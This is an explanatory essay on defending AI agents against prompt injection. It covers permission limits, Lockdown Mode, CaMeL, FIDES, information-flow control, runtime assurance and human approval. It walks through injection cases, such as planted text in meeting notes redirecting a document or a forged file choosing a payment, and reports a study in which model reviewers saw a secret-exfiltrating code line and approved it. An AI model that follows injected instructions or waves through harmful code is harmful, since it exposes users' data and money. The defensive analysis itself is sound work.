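Comparing an agent with a worker can lead a designer to set limits too high, because people work more slowly. A worker who handles 50 requests a day and can refund 100 euros each time can lose at most 5,000 euros a day. An agent that handles 5,000 requests a day under the same limit can lose 500,000. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about data. An agent with a person's login has the same access as that person but uses it differently, and can go through every available record. A worker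 also risks losing their job, which discourages some abuse. The agent therefore needs limits on totals that the employer may never have needed for staff.

A web address can carry private information out, as in the earlier example of a malicious image link. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses they receive. OpenAI's example of a limit on an agent is Safe Url, which is designed to detect when a request would pass on something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

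In most of the attacks OpenAI knows about, the model refuses before Safe Url is needed. A worst-case assessment assumes the model won't refuse, so the designer has to consider what Safe Url might miss and what a hurried user might confirm.

### What the limits cost, and who decides

OpenAI also offers an optional, stricter setting called Lockdown Mode, which switches off or restricts the features an attacker could use to get data out of ChatGPT. These restrictions apply in every conversation, even when there is no attack. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, users who turn the setting on lose agent mode and the deep research tool. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date, and it cannot download files for analysis.

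In return, ordinary code blocks most of the routes by which data could leave. Connected apps and unforeseen combinations still pose some risk, and an injected instruction can still cause a wrong answer. The mode also does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that most users do not need Lockdown Mode, which the company designed for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Other users see an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features and decide for themselves whether to use them. Willison welcomed the mode, but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. He had earlier said that leaving such decisions to users burdens them unfairly.

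A user can switch off, for a single chat, the ChatGPT mode that limits live web access. People are most likely to do this when a task needs the live web, which is also where an attacker can leave instructions. In a managed workspace, administrators assign the mode and choose which apps its users can reach. They are better placed than individual users to judge the risk, and they can consider how a leak would harm colleagues and customers as well as the user.

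The Australian Signals Directorate says designers and operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also wants organisations to state who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. It tells them to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security methods mature. That is sensible when nobody can estimate the losses, but it is too broad as a general rule, because spending 400,000 euros a year to prevent a loss the organisation can afford is a poor use of money. The directorate also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it could remove both the risk and the expense.

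Within a company, the team that builds an agent benefits from giving it wide access, while someone else is often harmed by a leak. Millstone and colleagues therefore divide the decision about access. Whoever is responsible for the data sets the maximum that any agent may do with it, and the policy for a particular agent can only lower that maximum. Their tests used imitation versions of two business systems and included 20 tasks in which the attacker adapted. The tests did not cover lasting human approvals or limits on totals over time, so they provide no evidence about the caps in the procurement example.

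A company can start with narrow permissions and widen them gradually, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. It can then count the legitimate requests that each limit refuses and estimate what those refusals cost, but it can't count the disasters that the limits prevented. Staff will complain about delayed payments, and a year without an attack will make the delays seem unnecessary. Whoever approves wider access should therefore have to recalculate the worst case first.

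## Can untrusted content be kept away from the system's decisions?

Limits on permissions hinder honest requests as well as hostile ones. The manager's assistant, for example, could not check her calendar after reading a stranger's request for a meeting. A designer can avoid some of this loss by splitting the system into one part that reads the email and another that decides what to do without ever seeing it.

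*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind such designs. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must not cause harm later either, for instance by carrying a secret in a link. The paper describes six patterns that apply this principle, all of which deliberately prevent the agent from doing some tasks.

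### Six design patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might send a customer a link to their last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. Whatever the customer writes, the chatbot can only do something on the list. The remaining worst case is therefore the most harmful action on the list, which the designer can find by reading the list. If the model fills in part of an action, such as an order number, the worst case includes every value the code accepts. But the pattern gives up much of a language model's usefulness. For an assistant that sorts a user's files, whoever wrote the list of commands would have to do most of the work.

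The plan-then-execute pattern lets the agent read tool results only after it has fixed its list of actions. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the assistant plans two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Instructions that an attacker has put in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add a second email, but they can change the email's text. In the worst case, the boss receives a message in the user's name written by the attacker, such as a request to approve an invoice. The pattern is much weaker if the plan fixes the kinds of action but not the files or destinations involved. If an assistant commits only to finding and moving files, injected instructions could still make it move a confidential file to a public network drive.

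In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each piece of untrusted content. Each copy has no tools and may return only something harmless, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers. For example, an agent emailing this month's invoices to the accounts department could have a separate copy check whether each file is an invoice. An attacker who plants a malicious file can get that file sent to accounts, but could have done the same with a fake invoice. The attacker can't get the payroll file sent, because a different copy reads it. The model that writes the email must not read the files, or the attacker's text would reach a model with access to email. An attacker who can plant many items has more influence, since a shop that summarises reviews this way would still count 500 fake ones.

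The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted content, while a quarantined model processes that content but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's outputs only by variable name. For example, it might issue an instruction to display `$SUMMARY`, and ordinary code then fills in the text.

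Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that other researchers found in his design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can add text to the notes may get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the change. The attacker can change the document's name in the same way, so in the worst case they can obtain any document the assistant can fetch.

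The code-then-execute pattern extends this by having the privileged model write a whole program, which can include loops and conditions. This makes more tasks possible, but each condition that depends on untrusted content lets an attacker choose between branches. If the program pays any invoice that a quarantined model classifies as genuine, the attacker only has to get a fake invoice classified that way. The worst case is the most harmful path through the program, with the attacker also choosing any values that come from untrusted content.

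Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes up the results. But the customer can still influence the query. In a chatbot that displays extracts from medication leaflets, for example, a manipulated search might leave out the warning about who should not take the drug, even though every sentence shown would be genuine.

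### How CaMeL works

In most of these patterns, an attacker can still change a value that the system then uses. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) also restricts where such values can go. It separates a task's control flow (which operations run, and in what order) from its data flow (how values move between those operations). CaMeL adds a check on the data flow to the dual LLM pattern's protection of the control flow.

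Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a program along these lines:

```
message = read_latest_email()
bob     = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=bob, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow.")
```

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program, which is written in a restricted version of Python. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) write in *CaMeLoT* that these tags record the value's sources and who may read it. These capabilities differ from Hardy's, which were tokens that gave a program access to a file.

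In the example, `message` comes from an outside sender, so its source is untrusted. The interpreter gives `bob` the same source because the quarantined model derived it from `message`. The reminder's text comes from the user's request, so it counts as trusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. A sensible policy for `send_email` would require a trusted recipient. Here the address came from an email, so the system would ask the user to approve it unless it was already on a list of known addresses. The same check would keep Bob's document from the attacker who edited the meeting notes.

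The remaining worst case depends on the security policies. If nobody writes one for a tool that posts to a public website, the tool can leak private data. Willison likes the design but is nervous about expecting users to think through security policies, which he finds hard even after two decades in the field. Users who have to approve many requests may also start approving everything. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

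### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. AgentDojo also combines the tasks with prompt injections.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system completed 59 but did not stop every attack.

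In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks on and off. With the checks on, it completed 18 of 48 attempts (37.5 percent) with each of the two models tested. With the checks off, it completed 32 (about 67 percent) with one model and 34 (about 71 percent) with the other. The version without checks still had separate privileged and quarantined models, so these figures show how much the policies reduced task completion, not the effect of the whole design.

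Both tests come from developers of competing systems, who may have set CaMeL up less well than its own developers would. Earlier evaluations found smaller losses. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results for CaMeL and a similar system as a loss of up to 30 percent in task completion. All the results show that CaMeL reduces task completion, but they differ too much for a company to predict the reduction on its own tasks.

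The lack of successful attacks is also weaker evidence for the policies than it seems. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for that task, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 tested the control of data flow.

### Information-flow control

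CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Each piece of data has a label, and anything made from several pieces gets a label at least as restrictive as each of theirs. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, a summary of both is open only to

$$\{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}, \text{Cara}\} \cap \{\text{Ben}, \text{Cara}, \text{Dan}\} = \{\text{Ben}, \text{Cara}\}$$

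Trust works similarly, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted.

An ordinary agent with such labels becomes nearly useless soon after it reads an untrusted email, because everything in its context window then counts as untrusted and the policies block its consequential actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that avoids some of this. FIDES hides a value from the planning model only if the value's label is more restrictive than the context window's. The planning model can pass hidden values to tools without seeing them. It can also inspect a hidden value, but the whole context window then takes on that value's label, which can limit what the model is allowed to do afterwards.

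Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 84 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 64 | 50 | 65 | 64 | 61 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 50 |

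In the reported tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. So hiding values from the model was not enough, because the model sometimes retrieved them.

Hiding values caused most of the drop in task completion. Completion fell from 84 to 61 percent before FIDES enforced any policy, partly because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values or made unnecessary tool calls. Better models should reduce that drop. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES with policy checks completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent. But no model can complete the tasks that the policies are meant to block, such as reading a file and paying whomever it names.

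The benchmark's scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES with policy checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and decided that none was a real success. Across the designs they tested, the attacks they discounted included some that changed only the wording of an answer. Discounting those is fair when testing whether attackers can trigger forbidden actions, but a worst-case assessment has to include them because a false summary can do harm if somebody believes it.

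FIDES also lets a designer make exceptions for answers that carry little information. Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. To decide whether there is a request, the planning model needs only a yes or no answer, which a quarantined model can supply. An answer chosen from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so this one carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain a new instruction.

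This limits what an attacker can say, but not how much harm the answer can do. If the question is whether an invoice is genuine, one bit is enough to release a payment. The designer should therefore work out the worst outcome of each possible answer, as well as the number of bits.

### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori to see whether strict tracking must have such large drawbacks. The agent first writes a plan and practises in an artificial environment, where it can correct its mistakes without reading untrusted data. It then runs the finished plan on the real accounts. The plan may also endorse an untrusted value, which means declaring in advance that the system should treat it as trusted. An attacker can't ask for an endorsement because the agent writes the plan before it reads anything the attacker wrote.

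With its checks always on, Randori completed 75 percent of attempts at the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share. Both systems used GPT-5.2. With only 16 tasks and a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, the figure could easily be different elsewhere.

Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. Both successes were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. When the researchers removed endorsement, that attack failed, but task completion fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points with the two models they tested this way.

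Two in 1,296 is a misleading summary of the risk for a worst-case assessment, because once a plan endorses the contents of a file, whoever controls the file can choose the payment every time. The worst case is the largest payment the tool allows, so a cap on payments is still necessary.

Kolluri and colleagues dispute how researchers measure the cost. In earlier tests, protected agents had to finish every task without human approval, while ordinary agents could do anything and nobody had to approve it. Real products often ask. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, lets a programmer's agent read without permission but requires approval for other tool calls. They therefore count $v_i$, the number of actions in task $i$ that would need approval, and report the share of the $n$ tasks completed with no more than $k$ approvals each:

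$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of completed tasks with } v_i \le k}{n}$$

The Prudentia agent runs on top of FIDES and gives the planning model the policies, so that the model can look for a plan that complies. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9 percent more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and it reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Some of the reduction in approvals comes from asking people to endorse data instead of individual actions. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. But a user who misses a malicious line in the email has then approved everything it leads to, while approving the calls separately would have given them another chance to notice. Fewer approvals might make people read each one more carefully, but Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve the actions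 and did not test whether they would spot an attack.

Nikolaou and colleagues deal with plans that fail halfway. Suppose a company has a rule that nobody may cut a computer off from the network without approval from its security incident team. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it would discover the missing approval only after running the earlier steps. CaMeLoT instead turns the plan into a diagram of its possible paths and checks the rule on all of them before anything runs. In the notation of temporal logic, the rule is

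$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{isolated} \Rightarrow \text{approved})$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path". If a path breaks the rule, the system shows that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT assumes that any loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan, but this assumption does not hide violations. It also reduces a risk that checks on individual calls create, since an agent that stops halfway might already have cancelled an old order without placing the new one.

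Planning before seeing any data becomes harder as tasks get longer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer. Plans for these tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. A model's answer determined which path the agent took at about 24 of the 40 branches, so hostile text on the screen might steer the agent down many paths that the privileged model wrote for other situations. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, found that developers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because CaMeL's privileged model writes code for data it will never see. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at the output.

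### What "provable" covers

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means secret data cannot flow directly into an output an attacker can see. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker might infer from clues such as timing or the agent's choice of tools. For example, if an agent contacts a hospital only when a private test result is positive, anyone who sees the request can guess the result, even if the request doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues consider a rule against all leaks through tool choice too restrictive, since the agent could hardly use a public tool after reading anything private.

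Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property, noninterference. Let $x$ be an agent's public input, and let $s$ and $s'$ be any two secrets. If every run finishes, noninterference means that

$$P(\text{public output} \mid x, s) = P(\text{public output} \mid x, s')$$

so the public output reveals nothing about the secret. Whether a run finishes at all may still reveal something. The theorem covers agents that write and run their own code, and a proof checker has verified it for the program that runs Randori. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found gaps at the edges of what it tracks.

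These proofs assume that developers label data correctly and put a suitable policy on every dangerous tool, which a designer has to check for each system. Costa and colleagues could use the benchmark's attacks to label their data, marking a field as untrusted whenever an attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write. If it labels its customer records as trusted and forgets that customers type their own delivery instructions, the proof still holds but doesn't prevent an attack through that field.

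FIDES, Prudentia and CaMeLoT also treat the user's request as trusted. If a user pastes text from a malicious website into the request, these systems treat the attacker's text as trusted too.

The planning model is another weak point if the designer assumes it might pursue a wrong goal. In CaMeLoT, a value that the planning model writes directly into the plan counts as trusted. A hostile planning model could write in a criminal's account number, and a policy that checked only for untrusted values would allow the payment. Garby and colleagues point out that even a fully compromised model can do only what its tools and their policies permit. But if the payment policy doesn't limit the amount, the worst case is losing all the money in the account. These designs mainly protect against outsiders, so they do not replace limits on permissions.

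### Can a general-purpose agent have such guarantees?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several design patterns. In their safest design for a programming agent, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. Instructions hidden in the documentation would be unlikely to survive the conversion, but the programming agent also loses all the explanations and examples.

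The 2026 work challenges part of this view, since it suggests that a general-purpose agent can have guarantees about where data goes. Garby and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to every program in their language, so the guarantee does not depend on limiting an agent to one application. They also report that TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues that lets its agent read untrusted results as it works, resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across AgentDojo's four settings.

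They do not show that such an agent can safely do any task a user might give it. Costa and colleagues judged that the agent has to see the data before deciding what to do in about 44 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43 percent of its Slack tasks, compared with 5 percent of its workspace tasks and 10 percent of its travel tasks. When the data come from an untrusted source, the system has to refuse, ask a person or accept the risk. Garby and colleagues regard the document that tells an agent whom to pay as a limit of information-flow control, and note that CaMeL's developers excluded it from the attacks they set out to stop. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore still seem right about tasks in which a stranger's text legitimately determines what happens.

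A company can sometimes change the task so that the decision depends on data it trusts. For example, it could have an agent read only the order number from a bill in a file, rather than telling the agent to pay the bill. Ordinary code would then look up that order in the company's records and pay the recorded amount to the recorded account once the warehouse has confirmed delivery. A forged bill could still name the wrong order, but at worst the company would pay a real supplier earlier than it needed to.

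## How can a system check output that it cannot trust?

The company in the last example could accept an order number from an agent it did not trust, because ordinary code looked the number up. Checks like this work best when an answer is much easier to verify than to find. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only a few seconds. For some numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method finds the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, yet multiplying them takes a fraction of a second. A program can multiply the factors a model supplies and reject them if the product is wrong. As with a checked proof, the worst the model can do is fail to give a correct answer.

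A program can fully check few of the outputs that matter to a business. It can fully check a factorisation, but it can only partly check a refund and barely check a paragraph of advice, and a weaker check leaves more of the original worst case possible.

### The Simplex architecture

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

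*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted mechanism overrides a controller that nobody can fully verify. The software's response did not depend on why the jet was diving, so it would have pulled up in the same way if a faulty autopilot had caused the dive.

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, often a trained model, normally controls the system but comes with no guarantee. A safe controller does much less but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor switches control between the two.

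The difficulty is knowing when to switch. Suppose a car must not hit a wall. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken that rule, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore needs a smaller set of states, those from which the safe controller can obey the rule forever:

$$\text{Safe} = \{x : \phi(t; x) \in \text{Allowed for all } t \ge 0\}$$

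Here $\phi(t; x)$ is the state the system reaches after the safe controller runs for $t$ seconds from state $x$. As long as the monitor hands over control before the system leaves this set, the car will not hit the wall, whatever the learned controller outputs. Engineers do not have to repeat the proof when they retrain the model. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against using an arbitrary controller and present runtime assurance as an addition to other evidence of safety.

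### Stopping before a wall

Suppose the car is $d$ metres from the wall and moving at $v$ metres per second, and its brakes slow it by $a$ metres per second every second. It can stop in time if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) with $a = 8$, it needs 25 metres.

The monitor must brake before the wall is 25 metres away, because the learned controller may accelerate before the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate by 4 metres per second every second, the car can travel 2.02 metres and reach 20.4 metres per second between checks. It would then need 26.01 metres to stop, so the monitor has to brake if the wall is less than 28.03 metres away. At 30 metres, the monitor can safely leave the learned controller in charge until the next check, even if that controller accelerates as hard as it can.

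This guarantee holds only if the assumed braking strength and the measured distance are accurate. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, a car that starts braking 28 metres from the wall hits it at about 13 metres per second. If the monitor gets the distance from a trained vision model that overestimates by 10 metres, it brakes at 18 metres, and the car hits the wall at more than 10 metres per second even on a dry road.

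Engineers could assume that the road is always wet, but the monitor would then have to brake at about 54 metres in all weather. Simplex often has this problem. If the set of states that engineers can prove safe is too small, the safe controller repeatedly takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots. It describes a system that works out the safe region for the robot's current circumstances while the robot is running, and can switch between several safe controllers. In tests, the system kept the robots safe both when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller was a model trained to imitate examples.

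A rule that stops a car from hitting a wall does not ensure that the car can finish its trip. An attacker who controls the learned controller could repeatedly steer at the wall, so that the car keeps braking and blocks the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters focus on collisions, road boundaries and similar limits. It proposes also checking whether each command leaves the vehicle able to finish its task, for instance by reaching the remaining checkpoints within its budget.

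In ordinary software, the safe controller is often a rule that refuses an action or passes it to staff. Refusing can also cause harm, as the delayed refunds for dangerous kettles showed. Some actions, such as emailing a secret, cannot be stopped once they start, so the system has to check them beforehand.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation has a standard for runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. ASTM includes machine learning among its examples of such functions.

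Regulators have been more cautious. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) lists runtime assurance for AI as a research topic. It includes the question of why the second system should only be a backup if it can guarantee safety. One possible answer is that the backup can't do the main system's job. The F-16's backup software, for example, only levels the wings and pulls up, so it can't fly anyone to their destination. The roadmap also includes the harder question of how confident anyone can be in the backup's guarantee.

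Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare the FAA with EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. At the time, EASA planned to start by excluding machine learning from software and hardware at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. The FAA was deciding case by case. It had agreed on a way to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes, a level D function that leaves the decision to the pilot. The first version of a joint international standard was due in mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D.

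The rules are still changing. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be absent. According to a paper that EASA presented in September, AI tools may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, assessed runtime assurance and still called for significant advances in certification. Regulators evidently see independent checks as useful, but they have started with functions whose failure would do little harm.

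### Types, schemas and proofs

The most common way for software to check output automatically is with a schema, which lists the fields a message must contain and the values each may take. For a refund, the shop's schema might require an eight-digit order number, an amount between 0.01 and 500 euros, and one of three reasons. Ordinary code rejects any other request from the assistant, such as one for 5,000 euros or one with a paragraph of text where the amount should be.

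But the same schema accepts a 500-euro refund for a kettle that cost 50 euros. The code has to look up the price to catch that error, and it has to look up the warehouse's returns to catch a refund for a kettle the customer kept. A well-formed request can still be wrong in any way that the code doesn't check.

A type specifies what kind of value a variable holds, and in many languages a compiler checks the types before the program runs. The shop's programmers could define a type called `VerifiedCustomer`, which only the function that checks an email's sender can create. If the function that sends out records accepts only this type, the compiler rejects any code that passes it an address straight from the model, so programmers cannot forget the check. The compiler does not test whether the check works, so code with a sender check that accepts forged emails would still compile.

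A machine-verified proof can guarantee much more. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author states a claim precisely, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. The author can be a model that nobody trusts. Suppose a model writes a program $f$ that sorts lists, along with a proof that the program meets its specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that no item go missing or appear from nowhere:

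$$\text{ascending}(f(x)) \;\text{ and }\; \text{items}(f(x)) = \text{items}(x) \quad \text{for every list } x$$

A proof of this covers every possible list, which testing cannot do, but it does not limit how long the program takes to finish.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes AI agents that translate mathematics into Lean. The program that runs them saves an edit only if Lean builds the project. The paper adds a quality audit "beyond kernel acceptance". Such an audit is worthwhile because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the claim in the file, but not that the claim is the one the mathematicians intended. Lean also builds files in which the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and only issues a warning, so the surrounding code has to check for `sorry` too.

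The worst case therefore depends on who writes the specification. If the model writes it, an attacker who controls the model can choose one that a harmful program satisfies. If the shop's own engineers specify that the payment program may never refund more than 2,000 euros in any 24 hours, they can let an untrusted model write both the program and the proof. The proof does not guarantee that the refunds go to the right people, because the specification limits only the amount.

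### AI models as reviewers

For most text, nobody can write a specification that a checker could test it against. For example, whether the sentence "your kettle is safe to use" is true depends on the kettle. For code, Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as send a password to a stranger. A checker can catch all harmful code by rejecting whatever it cannot prove harmless, but it would then also reject a great deal of useful code.

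Many developers therefore have models review the work of other models. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, and suggests that every change could be required to pass an agent's review before it enters the shared code. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which is more cautious, applies the idea behind Simplex to changes that agents propose to cloud systems. Ordinary code enforces the approval procedure, but the paper acknowledges that judging whether a change is sensible "remains probabilistic".

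In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, Sidot (2026) tested a chain of such reviewers. Five models from three suppliers handled requests for software changes in turn. The first sorted the requests, the second wrote the code, the third scanned it for security problems, the fourth reviewed it, and the fifth approved and deployed it. Sidot submitted an outsider's request for a change that would send the software's secrets to the outsider's server. The secrets were fake and no data left the test. Sidot ran the test 280 times, using either a crude or a more persuasive version of the request.

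| Request | Security scanner | Runs that deployed the harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | Present | 2 of 40 |
| Persuasive | Present | 4 of 40 |
| Persuasive | Removed | 35% to 55%, in groups of 20 |

The scanning model passed about 80 percent of the harmful changes from the persuasive request. Reviewers' notes show that they saw the line that sent out the secrets and approved it anyway. A separate tool that looks for dangerous patterns in code flagged none of 40 such changes. Far fewer than 80 percent of the runs ended badly, partly because the model writing the code sometimes removed the secrets itself. The scanner still helped, since the harmful code got through three to four times as often without it.

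Sidot also tested whether the models relied on each other. When their instructions said that each was the only safeguard, the scanner blocked 41 percent of the crude requests, compared with 30 percent when the instructions mentioned other safeguards. That gap could easily be due to chance, and 4 of 60 runs deployed the harmful code in each case. Asking the scanner to explain what it had checked raised the share it blocked from 20 to 44 percent when it was told it was the only safeguard, but had no effect when it was told there were others.

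The runs covered a single scenario with one fixed set of models. Some of the models were old by July 2026, so newer reviewers might do better. The groups were also small, so for the worst result, 11 failures in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. Sidot's firm makes the AI firewall that recorded the runs, so it may have a commercial interest in the findings.

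Even so, the study is good evidence against assuming that a reviewing model will stop an attack. Using three suppliers did not prevent the failures, and every reviewer judged code that originated in the outsider's request. An attacker can also keep trying, so reviewers make harm less likely but do not change the worst case.

Sidot recommends a control that tracks where each request came from and handles it based on its source, regardless of its content. For instance, ordinary code could hold every change that began with an outsider until an employee approves it. The company can also limit what an approved change could do. If the software can connect only to approved addresses and holds only the secrets it needs, the harmful line has fewer secrets to send and may have nowhere to send them.

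### Human approval

An employee may notice things that a model misses, but people also defer to a machine that is usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 to 46 percent.

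People also tire of warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of earlier research by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often the right decision, but people who do this repeatedly learn to dismiss alerts without reading them.

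Neither study was about approving an agent's actions, so the percentages may not apply here, but the same conditions can arise. Suppose a clerk at the shop reviews 200 refund requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The clerk sees a malicious request about once every 50 working days, and so has almost no chance to learn what an attack looks like. The clerk also has good reason to hurry, because spending 30 seconds on each request takes an hour and 40 minutes a day, while approving everything unread is the right decision 99.99 percent of the time.

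EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. The F-16 instructor saw the dive and understood it, but he could only talk to the pilot, who was unconscious. An employee who learns of an agent's action only after it has happened is similarly unable to stop it.

Designers can make approval more reliable by asking for it rarely, when the stakes justify a careful look, and by giving people enough time. The request should show what will really happen. Ordinary code can take the recipient and the amount directly from the tool call and display them, so the clerk does not have to rely on the assistant's description. A clerk who sees "500 euros to an account this customer has never used" is more likely to notice a problem than one who sees "routine refund for a loyal customer".

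### When must a checker be assumed to fail?

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) gives recommendations for NASA that also suit other software. A checker should be simpler than the system it monitors and receive trustworthy inputs. Whatever makes the main system fail must not also disable the checker. Engineers should verify the checker to a standard that matches the worst outcome it is meant to prevent.

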